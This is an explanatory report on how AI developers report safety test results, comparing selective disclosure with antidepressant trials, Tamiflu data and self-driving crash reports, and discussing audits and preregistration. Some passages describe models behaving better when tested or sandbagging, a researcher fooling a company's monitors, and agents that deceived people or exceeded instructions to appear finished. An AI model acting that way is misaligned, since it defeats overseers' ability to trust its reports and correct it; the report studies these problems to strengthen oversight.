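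Now suppose every company runs five independent versions of the test on its model and publishes a pass if it gets one. A safe model almost never fails all five. An unsafe model fails all five with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%, so 67 of the 100 unsafe models pass at least once. Of the 167 models with a pass to publish, 100 are safe, so the reader's confidence should rise only to 60%. With 20 versions, it would be barely above 50%, and a published pass would be almost no evidence that a model is safe.

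The extra tests aren't the problem, because a reader who saw all five results would usually learn far more than from one test:

| What the reader knows | Confidence that the model is safe |
|---|---|
| It passed the only test, chosen in advance | 83% |
| It passed at least one of five | 60% |
| It passed all five | Over 99.9% |
| It passed exactly four of five | 97% |
| It passed exactly three of five | 30% |
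| It passed exactly one of five | Under 0.01% |

These figures depend on strong assumptions. Real models aren't simply safe or unsafe, and nobody knows the true pass rates. The figures also assume that the five versions are independent, so an unsafe model that passes one by luck is no more likely to pass another. If every model passed either all five or none, choosing among them would make no difference and the figure would stay at 83%. Real tests probably fall somewhere in between.

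The 60% figure is also correct only if the reader knows there were five tests. Someone who thinks the company is equally likely to have run one test or five should be about 69% confident. Most readers of a system card have no basis for even a rough guess at the number of tests.

Companies have good reasons to repeat a test, such as finding a broken task or writing a better prompt. But if engineers look for faults only after a bad result, and stop once the model passes, they will produce the same bias without anyone cheating.

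### Selective reporting on a public leaderboard

The best-documented case of selective reporting in AI concerns rankings of how much people like a model's answers, not safety. On the website Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into a rating for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private versions of its models there before it released Llama 4. Companies did not have to publish the scores of their private versions, so they could publish only the best score.

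A rating based on a limited number of votes depends partly on luck, and the highest of several ratings is likely to have benefited from it. To test this, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four models from other companies or laboratories ranked between them. When they entered two different versions of a larger model, the scores were 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

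LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said any developer could test several versions, under a policy published in March 2024. It also objected to a simulation in which private testing raised a model's score by 100 points, because the result depended on a spread of scores that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. That criticism seems right. The paper also gives two different results for the simulation, a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 from 20 versions in another. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

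LMArena's reply about the identical models is weaker. It attributed the difference between the two scores to ordinary statistical noise, since their margins of error overlapped. But a company exploits that noise when it enters several versions and keeps the best score.

LMArena argued more convincingly that the advantage shrinks over time, because people keep voting after a model goes public and the new votes gradually correct a lucky score. It estimated that a company that tested 50 versions would be only about 11 points ahead after 3,000 votes. If a company had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena also planned to label its scores "provisional" until enough new votes had come in. Safety scores in system cards aren't corrected this way because the public doesn't rerun the tests, so a lucky result can stand for as long as people cite the card.

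### What does silence mean?

A reader might try to get around these obstacles by assuming the worst about any result that a company doesn't publish. This can work very well, as the economists Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981) showed in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and *Good News and Bad News*, respectively.

In an invented example, four companies run the same safety test and score 90, 70, 50 and 30. Buyers know that every company has a score, and they assume that any company that hasn't published got the average score of those that haven't. At first that average is 60, so the company with 90 gains by publishing. The average of the other three is 50, so the company with 70 publishes too. The last two average 40, so the company with 50 publishes. Buyers now know three of the scores and can infer that the remaining company did worst, even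 though no law required anyone to publish. Economists call this "unraveling", according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018).

The argument assumes that companies can stay silent but can't lie, and that publishing costs them nothing. Milgrom also specifies that the audience "can detect any withholding of information", which readers of system cards usually can't do.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, worked out what happens when the audience isn't sure that a company has any information to withhold. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, but only half of the companies ran the test, and the others can't prove that they didn't. Buyers who reason correctly will treat silence as a score of about 41, because a silent company might have a bad score or none at all. Companies that scored above 41 publish, and those that scored below it stay silent, so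 buyers can't distinguish them from the companies that never ran the test. Buyers therefore treat a company with a score of 5 as if it had scored 41, and they slightly underrate the untested companies, which would average 50 if tested.

A company gains less from silence as buyers become more certain that it ran the test. If buyers know that 90% of companies ran the test, they will treat silence as a score of about 24. Full unraveling returns only when they know that every company ran it.

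Like the buyers in Dye's model, readers of system cards cannot tell why a result is missing. If a card has no result for a particular weapons test, the company may have failed the test, never run it, or discarded it because the tasks were broken. The last explanation is especially convenient for a company that wants to hide a failure. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose quality tests are sometimes inconclusive, and who can therefore withhold a bad result and let buyers assume there was no clear result to report.

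Even a company with an excellent score might withhold it to avoid helping attackers or competitors, so it would sometimes be unfair to assume that a withheld score is bad. But a list of the tests a company ran would reveal much less than the results would, and it would let readers see which results were missing.

### What outsiders can test for themselves

Outsiders who can test a model themselves don't have to rely on the company's results. Such testing works best for proving a company wrong. If a company claims that its model never helps with a certain attack, one reproducible transcript of it helping is enough to refute the claim, no matter how many of the company's own tests the model passed.

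A claim about a rate is harder to refute. Suppose the company says that its model fails once in a thousand attempts, and a researcher finds three failures in 300. If the company's figure were right, three or more failures would occur in only about one in 280 such tests. But the company can reply that the researcher's prompts were harder than its own, and nobody can settle the argument unless the company has published its prompts. A failure rate on one set of prompts may not apply to another. Kaur compared two well-known sets of attack prompts with about 9,000 real user queries and found that the attack prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This is not necessarily a fault, since attack prompts are supposed to be unusual.

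It is much harder for an outsider to show that a model is safe. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes test results as lower bounds on a model's abilities, meaning that the model can do at least what testers got it to do. If testers fail to get it to complete a dangerous task, someone with better prompts, better software or more time might still succeed.

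Outsiders with ordinary accounts also can't test every model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits, points out that a developer may use a dangerous system only internally, or give certain customers a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's Model 2, for example, was an internal model.

Testing a version of a model with fewer safeguards shows what someone could do after stealing the model or getting around its safeguards. CAISI gets such versions from developers, but an outsider usually sees only the public version's refusals.

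A model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual, or deliberately do worse on a test of dangerous abilities. More runs don't solve this problem, because the calculations above assume that each run is an independent chance to see a failure. If the model behaves well whenever it seems to be in a test, 10,000 clean runs show only how it behaves in tests. A reader who thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous but hides it perfectly in tests has no reason to lower that estimate after any number of clean runs.

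Invited evaluators have a better chance of noticing such behaviour, because they may see the model's raw written reasoning or logs of how it behaves in everyday work. Even they can't be sure, since a model may not write down its reasons.

### Is it too early to verify safety claims?

More access helps only if there is a definite claim to check. Cotra doubts that claims about losing control of AI are usually that definite. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on those tests. She adds that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about this risk, so even a perfect check of every claim would leave some questions unanswered.

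She therefore wants outside investigators to work more like scientists than auditors, forming hypotheses about the risk and looking for many kinds of evidence. Publishing that evidence would bring in scientists from outside the industry, who would be harmed by a catastrophe but have much less to gain than company staff from developing AI faster. It would also make weak or overly friendly evaluators easier to spot, because other experts could examine how they reached their conclusions.

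Brundage and colleagues argue that audits should start now. They want independent experts with secure access to private information to check companies' claims and compare their practices with agreed standards. Without independent checks, they argue, customers can't tell a careful developer that spends more on safety from a careless one that makes the same claims for less money. They also argue that early customs about access will influence what later laws can realistically demand. As evidence that testing helps, they cite the British and American government institutes, whose tests have found safety problems that developers fixed before release.

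One proposal for auditing AI companies defines four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which is the proposal's near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors use more private information and look at the company as a whole. At the highest, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels aren't feasible yet.

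The two sides partly agree. Cotra considers auditing a valuable long-term aim, and Brundage and colleagues accept that audits need meaningful standards. Cotra thinks such standards don't exist yet for loss of control. Three METR employees are among the auditing proposal's many co-authors, although co-authors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

Cotra's objection is convincing for broad claims such as "the risk of losing control is low", but many claims in a system card are narrower. An auditor can check whether a company tested the version it released, how many runs it made, how many failed and whether it left out other tests. METR didn't need a theory of AI risk to find that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as negative. Checks like these can start now and would also produce some of the evidence Cotra wants.

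AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, combines parts of both approaches. It calls on every frontier company to take in independent evaluators, who would have full editorial control and disclose their methods, their findings and the terms of their access. Companies should bring in several evaluation organisations and encourage them to report where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff. Disagreement between evaluators who have seen the evidence would help readers who can't see it judge how uncertain the conclusion is.

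### What regulators lose

When records are missing, the public loses a way to decide which companies to trust. A regulator also loses grounds to act, because it may have to justify a fine or restriction in court, where a suspicious gap in a system card is poor evidence. Many people who shape AI policy also want strong evidence before they commit to far-reaching rules, according to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). If companies hold most of that evidence, they can delay regulation by not sharing it.

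Regulators also lose the ability to apply their own standard of caution. In Kaur's example, a regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one should want the odds in favour of safety to reach 100 to 1. If an unsafe model fails in 1% of runs and an acceptable one half as often, reaching those odds from even odds takes 915 runs without a failure, or 9,204 if both rates are ten times lower. A regulator who reads only that a model "passed" can't tell whether the company did 50 runs or 10,000, so has to accept whatever level of risk the company chose.

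A regulator with enough power can make unraveling work, though the public can't. Milgrom lists regulated firms and their regulators among the situations the theory covers. If officials know which tests a company ran, they can assume the worst about any result it withholds, so the company has a strong reason to hand over all but the very worst. The EU's AI Office comes closest to this, because it gets full results rather than summaries. California's officials can't tell a failed test that a company leaves out of its summary from a test it never ran.

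## How have medicines and cars dealt with withheld safety data?

Unlike California's AI officials, US drug regulators can usually tell whether a test failed or never happened. A company that wants to use a trial to get a drug approved has to register the trial with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and specify in advance how it will measure the result. Researchers have used the FDA's records to count the trials whose disappointing results never reached doctors.

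### Antidepressants in journals and in the FDA's files

Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials with what medical journals had published about the same trials. The trials tested 12 antidepressants on 12,564 patients. The FDA judged a trial positive if the drug beat a placebo on the main outcome the company had chosen beforehand. The researchers called a trial questionable if, for example, it missed its main outcome but succeeded on several secondary ones.

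| FDA's judgement | Trials | Article agreed with the FDA | Article presented the trial as positive, against the FDA's view | No article found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read every article would have found 51 trials, 48 of them apparently positive. That is a success rate of 94%, compared with 51% in the FDA's files. Another 23 trials, involving 3,449 patients, had no article. Eleven trials were questionable or negative in the FDA's files but positive in the articles, which presented some other result as the main one. Nine of these articles left out the planned main result altogether. Doctors were in much the same position as someone who reads about the one test a company passed but not the four it failed.

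The missing trials also made the drugs look more effective. Effect size is the difference between the average results of the drug and placebo groups, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients' results vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The average effect size was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, or 32% higher. For individual drugs, the increase ranged from 11% to 69%.

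When Turner and colleagues combined all the trials, all 12 drugs still beat placebo, but by a smaller margin than in the journal articles. They couldn't tell whether the companies had failed to submit the missing trials or the journals had rejected them. They may also have slightly overcounted the missing trials, because they ignored articles that covered several trials at once.

The researchers could make the comparison only because the FDA had written its own reviews and released them. Colleagues had obtained paper copies of the reviews for the eight older drugs under FOIA, and the reviews for the other four were on the FDA's website. The reviews were the agency's analyses, not the companies' files. The FDA had long maintained that FOIA did not cover the companies' own test data, according to *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012).

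Even the released reviews had gaps. For *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, another group requested the FDA's files on six antidepressants. The files lacked the average improvement in nine trials, none of which had shown a significant benefit. The group found the figures for four of these trials on the website of the drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), which had agreed in a 2004 lawsuit to post details of all its trials. Unpublished results made public this way also helped researchers discover that GSK's diabetes drug Avandia might cause heart attacks. European regulators suspended the drug in 2010.

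Reporting has since improved. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals had accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%). For the older drugs, by the 2022 paper's count, they had accurately reported only 11% of negative trials. The inflation in effect size fell from 0.10 to 0.05. New rules on registering and reporting trials took effect in the meantime and may have helped, though four drugs are too few to prove it. For one of the four, vilazodone, journals published both positive trials and none of the five negative ones.

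### The fight over Tamiflu

In the 2000s governments spent billions on stockpiles of flu drugs, mainly Roche's Tamiflu, expecting them to prevent pneumonia and keep people out of hospital. Most of the evidence for Tamiflu came from one 2003 article that combined ten of Roche's trials. Roche had paid for the analysis and employed some of its authors.

Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, had relied on that article in its 2006 review. In 2009, during the swine flu pandemic, the British and Australian governments asked for an update. A reader then told the reviewers that only two of the ten trials had been published, according to *Multisystem failure* (2014) by Jefferson and Doshi, two of the reviewers. The article's authors said they didn't have the data and referred the reviewers to Roche.

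The reviewers wanted the full clinical study reports, which can run to thousands of pages each and include the trial's plan, methods of analysis and detailed results. These reports are much more informative than journal articles. *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* describes a check of documents from 16 German drug assessments. Study reports gave complete information on 90% of the items an assessor needs, while journal articles did so for 46%.

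Roche first offered the reviewers a contract that would have required them to keep the data and the contract's existence secret. The reviewers refused because they could not have explained where their conclusions came from. In December 2009 Roche publicly promised full reports "within the coming days", but it sent only about 3,200 pages of extracts. Doshi and colleagues list the reasons Roche gave over the next two years for not sending the rest, including that the reviewers might not be independent, that they already had all the detail they needed, and that assessing medicines was the job of regulators.

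The reviewers also filed a freedom of information request with the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which approves many of Europe's drugs. In 2011 it gave them more than 20,000 pages from 16 study reports, but only one of the reports was complete. For at least 15 trials the EMA had never received the full report, apparently because it hadn't asked for it. As with the diabetes data in *Forsham*, requesters could get only what the agency had obtained.

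Roche released 77 full reports in 2013, after the reviewers had waited about three and a half years and campaigned for them with the medical journal BMJ. GSK released 30 on its rival drug, Relenza.

Their new review, *Oseltamivir for influenza in adults and children* (2014), found that Tamiflu (generic name oseltamivir) shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours but made no measurable difference to how many went to hospital. The 2003 article had reported a 59% reduction in hospital admissions. About one fewer adult in 100 developed pneumonia, but no trial had confirmed the diagnosis with laboratory tests. In the five trials whose forms asked doctors for more detail about the diagnosis, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. For every 100 adults treated, about four more had nausea and five more vomited. Tamiflu helped prevent flu symptoms in people who took it before they fell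 ill.

The full reports also showed which questions the trials could not have answered. Half the trials had no plan to measure complications, and none of the Tamiflu reports defined pneumonia. Only 13 of more than 24,000 participants in the trials of both drugs died, too few to tell whether either drug saved lives.

The FDA had known much of this since 1999. It had read full reports, called the benefits "modest" and made Roche state on the label that Tamiflu had not been shown to prevent serious bacterial infections. But the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), another US agency, told the public that the drug reduced complications. Outsiders could see that the two agencies disagreed, but they couldn't tell which was right without the reports. The public could face the same problem if an AI regulator and a developer drew opposite conclusions from the same confidential tests.

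Experts have kept disagreeing since publication, but they can now argue about the evidence itself. Roche called the review's methods "often unclear and inappropriate", as Pulse reported in *Gold standard review casts further doubt on benefit of antivirals for flu*, and the CDC continued to recommend the drugs. Later research supports the reviewers on hospital admissions. Hanula, Bortolussi-Courval and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza*, combined 15 trials with 6,166 patients and found no reduction in admissions. But Bai, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Oseltamivir Treatment vs Supportive Care for Seasonal Influenza Requiring Hospitalization*, found that among 11,073 patients already in hospital, the risk of death was 1.8 percentage points lower for those who got the drug early. That study did not assign patients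 to treatment at random, so other differences between the groups may explain the result.

### What the law now requires, and who obeys it

US law requires researchers to register most drug trials within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, and to post a summary of the results on a public website within a year of finishing the main measurements. It exempts phase 1 trials, the earliest safety trials. Since 2022, an EU regulation has also required a summary of results, with a version for lay readers, generally within a year of a trial's end.

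Under its Policy 0070, the EMA also publishes the full clinical reports that companies submit when they apply to sell a drug, after redacting them. Anyone who registers for an account can read them. The first came out in October 2016. The EMA suspended the policy in December 2018 as part of its business continuity plans (Quigley, *Policy 0070 relaunch*, 2023) and began restarting it in 2023. It now has to publish the reports within 120 days of its expert committee's opinion on a drug, according to Mondaq's *EMA relaunches Policy 0070 on publication of clinical data*. Since April 2025, the policy has covered all new applications, including failed and withdrawn ones. Researchers studying a new flu drug might wait months for the reports instead of years, but they would get only what the company had submitted.

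Many companies and universities don't obey the rules on summaries. In March the FDA (2026) reported that 29.6% of the trials very likely covered by the US law had no results on the website. It sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. The FDA can fine offenders up to $10,000 a day, or about $3.6 million for a trial that is a year late, but it had not fined anyone in the previous five years, according to RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*. In October it sent formal noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex, as Russo (2026) reported in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*.

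European compliance looked even worse in May 2026. Bruckner, the study's lead author, wrote in *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law* that of the first 234 trials due to report under the new regulation, 116 had done so on time and 20 late, while 98 had published no real results. The researchers also found 47 supposed results documents that left out a main outcome, the number of participants or both. Some didn't make clear whether the trial had recruited any patients.

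By November the EMA was reporting that fewer than 10% of trials were missing results that were due (Bruckner, 2026, *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting*). The EMA had begun emailing reminders to companies and universities that wanted them, and some of the improvement is probably real. But the two figures may not count the same thing, because the EMA knows which trials have extensions. Regulators also still don't seem to check whether a results document contains the results.

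### Crash reports with the description missing

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, so regulators have no pre-sale trial records to release. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) instead collects evidence of problems on the road. Its Standing General Order, issued in June 2021, requires companies to report serious crashes involving self-driving vehicles or cars whose software steers and controls speed while a driver supervises. The order applies if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. Companies originally had one day to report the worst crashes, but a 2025 amendment gave them five.

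NHTSA publishes the reports as a spreadsheet. Its first release, in June 2022, listed 392 crashes over about ten months involving cars with driver assistance, and 273 of the cars were Teslas. These counts don't show whether Tesla's system was more dangerous than its rivals', partly because Tesla had far more of these cars on the road. Its cars could also send it crash data automatically, while some other carmakers learned of crashes only when a customer complained. The spreadsheet doesn't include how far each company's cars drove with the system on, so readers can't calculate a crash rate. They can't calculate an incident rate from OpenAI's list of agent incidents either.

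Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a crash report confidential: the version of the driving software, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the written description of the crash. Through 2025, Tesla routinely asked for all three to be withheld, including in early reports on the robotaxi service it launched in Austin that June. Readers could learn roughly where and when a Tesla crashed, how fast it was going and whether anyone was hurt, but not what the software did. Waymo, which runs a larger driverless taxi service, let NHTSA publish its descriptions, so at least one company did not consider them too sensitive to release.

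The Washington Post sued NHTSA under FOIA for the missing information. Tesla argued in 2025 that competitors could use it to judge how well each version of its hardware and software worked. Tesla may well be right, but safety researchers would want the information for the same reason, and under FOIA's Exemption 4 a judge cannot weigh their interest against the company's.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

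The antidepressant researchers could count the missing trials because companies had registered them before anyone knew the results. They could spot the misleading articles because the FDA had the full data and had done its own analysis. The Tamiflu reviewers had neither a complete list of trials nor the full reports, and they would not have had to spend years writing letters if companies had been required to publish the reports. The EU's AI Office gets developers' full results, but no law requires developers to register their tests before running them.

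The FDA can also refuse to approve a drug until the company hands over the evidence, a power that few AI regulators can match. In the United States, a developer can release an AI model without anyone's approval.

Drug trials are also easier to compare than AI tests. Psychiatrists have standard scales for scoring depression, and a trial can use the same scale to compare a drug with a placebo. AI evaluators have no agreed measure of whether a model would help with a weapon or try to escape human control. A list of planned tests would still show which tests a company left out, but it might not show whether the tests were any good.

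Timing also matters more for AI than for medicines. The stockpiled Tamiflu was the same drug that Roche had tested in the 1990s, so the trial results were still useful in 2014. A frontier developer may replace a model within months and change its safeguards within weeks. If AI companies had a year to publish results, as drug companies do, many would describe models that customers no longer used. Car software also changes between crashes, which makes the version number that Tesla withheld more important.

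Some AI test records are also dangerous to publish. An evaluator who found that a model could help design a dangerous virus could not safely release the transcripts. A table of a drug's side effects doesn't help anyone hurt people, so the EMA can publish a study report after removing patients' details and a few commercial secrets. The Tamiflu reviewers published all 107 study reports alongside their review so that anyone could check their work.

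## Are the reasons for secrecy good, and could claims be checked without full publication?

The case for secrecy is clearest for records that explain how to make a weapon. Companies and governments also have to consider competitors, leaked test questions, security, lawsuits and whether their staff will be candid. Each reason applies more strongly to some safety test records than to others, and there are ways to check a claim while keeping sensitive records private.

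### What each reason covers

A transcript in which a model explains how to make a virus more contagious is dangerous whoever publishes it. Test questions and scoring rules can be dangerous too, because the rules for grading a weapons task have to describe what a good plan contains. Governments may want to hide such questions even from the developer. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial in which the UK's AISI and Anthropic tried out a way to hide the government's biology questions from the company and the company's model from the government. There is little evidence of how much a published record would help an attacker, because nobody wants to run the experiment, but the possible harm is large enough to justify caution anyway.

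The dangerous information is in the details, though. Knowing that a model gave dangerous help in three of 300 runs of a test doesn't help anyone make a virus. A bad score might show attackers which model to try, so a company could reasonably withhold the score until it has fixed the safeguards, but not indefinitely.

Anthropic made a strong version of the competition argument when it told MPs that the evidence it had cut from METR's report could speed up other developers. Such information is valuable: Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) point out in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that even the size of a model's files can be sensitive. Their company, Tinfoil, makes a platform for such audits.

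The competition argument applies to training methods, computing power and measures of how quickly algorithms are improving. It applies to much less of a weapons or hacking test, because a rival gains little from knowing how often someone else's model refused a request. A company could also promise to publish its research figures later, since figures from 2026 will probably be of little use to a rival in 2028. And, as with the Commons committee, competition is a poor reason to refuse a confidential copy to people who don't build AI.

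The best-supported reason for secrecy is the worry that test questions will leak into training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites one study that found strong signs of leaked benchmark questions in about half of 31 models, and another that found that leaks inflate scores, especially for larger models. On a safety test, a leak could make a model look safer than it is. This justifies withholding the questions, the answers and any transcript that contains them, but not the scores or the number of questions. A tester can also publish the questions after retiring the test. The argument is weaker when a company tests its own model, because the company already has the questions and could train on them by accident. Anthropic admits it has done this with some evaluations. If anything, the risk of leaks is a reason for outside testers to keep their questions from the developer.

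Security is a reason to limit how many organisations hold a developer's secrets. METR, which had two security incidents in 2026, has put considerable effort into security. Besides having confidentiality rules, it accepts logins to most of its systems only from approved devices and keeps a log of mistakes and near misses. Such precautions are a good answer to a company's objections to sharing records with a careful evaluator, but they don't make it safe to publish a model's weights or an unfixed weakness in a company's defences.

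A company can still reveal that a weakness exists without explaining how to exploit it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that a METR researcher working inside Anthropic played the part of a misbehaving AI and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, which stand in for a model's written reasoning. The account doesn't tell readers how to get past the monitors.

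Companies seldom publicly cite legal liability as a reason for secrecy, but it probably influences what they write down. A report that a model gave dangerous help could become evidence in a lawsuit by anyone the model later harms. This should worry the public too, because a company that can be sued over risks it knows about may choose not to look for them. When METR proposed wider disclosure, it acknowledged that developers might avoid discovering risks, according to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, an automated summary. Liability could explain why a company is reluctant to release staff warnings and analyses of incidents. But a court can order the company to hand over those records, so secrecy mainly keeps them from people who aren't suing. If the law requires a test, the company can't protect itself by not running it.

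Staff may also write less candidly if they expect strangers to read their emails. FOIA's exemption for internal advice is based on that theory, which is plausible, though it is hard to measure what people chose not to write. The argument applies to emails, drafts and meeting notes, but not to scores or transcripts, which the test software records whatever staff think of them. Employers can also discourage candour more than outside readers can, as the complaint by OpenAI's fired researchers suggests.

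These reasons give a company little cause to hide which version it tested, how many times it ran each test or how many runs failed. The main exception is a test whose name would reveal a threat that attackers haven't thought of.

### Registering tests before running them

A company that wants readers to believe it published all its results could register its tests in advance, as drug companies do with trials. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI evaluations, asks testers to register their methods, hypotheses and rules for interpreting the results after developing a test but before running it. Testers should also check beforehand that the questions and scoring work, and record how well they expect the model to do. They could still fix a broken task later but would have to report the change.

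A company can register its plan without revealing dangerous questions by publishing a hash of the plan, which is a short string of characters calculated from the file. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly work back from the string to a long file. If the company publishes the hash in March and shows the plan to an auditor in June, the auditor can recalculate the hash to confirm that the plan hasn't changed.

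The hash doesn't show that the company registered the test before running it. The company could run ten tests privately and register only the three that its model passed. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) tries a solution to a similar problem in academic research, where people can try different models and settings until one gives the result they want. The researchers first tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models. On March 25, 2026, they registered their full protocol, including rules for choosing future models. They then tested the six eligible models that came out afterwards, which they couldn't have tried beforehand.

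Registering tests in advance works less well for a developer, because it has early versions of its next model long before anyone else and could test them without registering. Someone would have to check its computing logs for unregistered runs. Frontier developers do publish some danger thresholds in advance, in their safety frameworks, but no law requires them to register the tests. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that registration can make projects longer and more stressful, although researchers generally recommend it.

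### Reporting every test the same way

Under a common reporting standard, companies would answer the same questions in every system card. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) suggests some that journal reviewers could ask: whether the researchers shared their prompts and model specifications in advance, how many configurations they tested, and whether they planned the extra checks on their results or thought of them afterwards. A standard for safety tests could also ask for the number of runs, the number of failures and how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities.

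A standard form makes missing answers easy to notice and replaces vague phrases such as "no meaningful help" with numbers that are either right or wrong. The answers could still be false, but California and New York forbid false statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that enters a false number takes a bigger legal risk than one that writes a vague sentence.

Several bodies, including Canada's industry department and NIST, have written guidance of this kind. Developers don't have to follow it, and few system cards give both the number of runs and the number of failures.

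### Auditors with different amounts of access

An auditor could compare those numbers with the logs. The audit proposal by Brundage and colleagues sets out what auditors would need at each of its four levels of assurance:

| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | What they could establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Some errors in claims about one system |
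| 2: moderate | Months | Also samples of test logs, computing records, unredacted safety arguments and staff from several departments | Whether the company ran a sample of its tests as described |
| 3: high | Several years | Also the models' inner workings, and anything else that worries the auditors | More subtle errors, and some deception |
| 4: very high | Continuous | All the company's systems, hardware and governance | Whether the company is deceiving them in any way that matters |

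At the second level, auditors would also check statistically that the model they tested is the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues expected such audits to become possible by the middle of 2026. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research that autumn came close to this level in some ways, but METR did not have access to the unreleased models. Even a full second-level audit would be better at catching mistakes than fraud.

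Under the proposal, auditors would examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can still mislead people about the danger. The company might have a riskier model that only staff use, or it might loosen a filter the week after the audit. Each finding should therefore list the assumptions it depends on and expire when one of them stops being true.

People who can't see the evidence have to trust the auditor. To make that easier, auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving to or from a job in the industry. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. A supervisory body, modelled on the one that oversees American accounting firms, could take away an auditor's accreditation.

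Companies could correct factual errors before publication. The public might see a summary or redacted report, while the company's board, and sometimes a regulator, received the full version. Auditors would need a guaranteed right to publish, because otherwise a company could block an unfavourable report. At a minimum, auditors should always be able to publish their conclusion, how confident they are in it, and whether the company removed anything important. METR's recent agreements with Anthropic include part of this.

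### Secure rooms and regulators

A few auditors could read the most sensitive records in a secure room at the company's offices, under a strict confidentiality agreement and without taking copies. Companies already share secrets on controlled terms with financial auditors, security testers and potential buyers. A secure room could meet the objection Anthropic raised with the Commons committee, because MPs or their advisers could read METR's full report without it leaving the building. Everyone else would have to trust the people who read the records, and nobody could recheck them if those people's accounts later differed.

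A regulator that keeps its own unredacted copy, as the EU's AI Office can, avoids that problem. It can return to the evidence after an accident and compare what the company knew with what it published. But keeping another copy adds a security risk.

Brundage and colleagues also suggest having an AI model summarise or analyse records that are too sensitive to share even with auditors. That would limit what people see, but auditors would need a way to check that the model's summary could be trusted, which is close to the question the audit is meant to answer.

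### Protecting people who test from outside

Independent testers can test a released model without the company's records, but the company could close their accounts or sue them for breaking its terms of use. Someone who repeatedly asks a model for help with a cyberattack as a test looks much like an attacker. A safe harbour is a law or promise that protects people who test in good faith. Brundage and colleagues want it to cover only testers who follow established good practice, so that real attackers can't use it as an excuse.

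Such protection avoids most of the arguments about secrecy, because the transcripts belong to the tester. A tester who finds a dangerous flaw could report it privately and give the company time to fix it before publishing. Software companies have worked with security researchers this way for many years. Readers also don't have to trust the tester as much, because other people can try the same prompts. But the protection doesn't remove the other limits of outside testing, such as not being able to test models that only staff use.

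### METR's proposal on loss of control

Outside testing is least useful for judging whether a company could lose control of its own AI agents, because most of the evidence is inside the company. In *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* (June 2025), METR calls for developers to disclose more about how they train their models and what their internal models can do, including models they never release. According to PulseAugur, information too sensitive for the public could go to a government body, outside researchers or a trusted intermediary.

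METR tried a version of this in its pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In a post reproduced in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR described examining AI agents' "means" (what harmful actions they could take), "motive" (why they might try) and "opportunity". To judge means, METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own systems. For motive, it relied mainly on real incidents, including some that companies had reported to it privately, and put little weight on tests that measure a model's tendencies. For opportunity, it studied how well the companies monitored their agents.

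The evidence on the agents' motives was mixed. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish, or to appear to have finished. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

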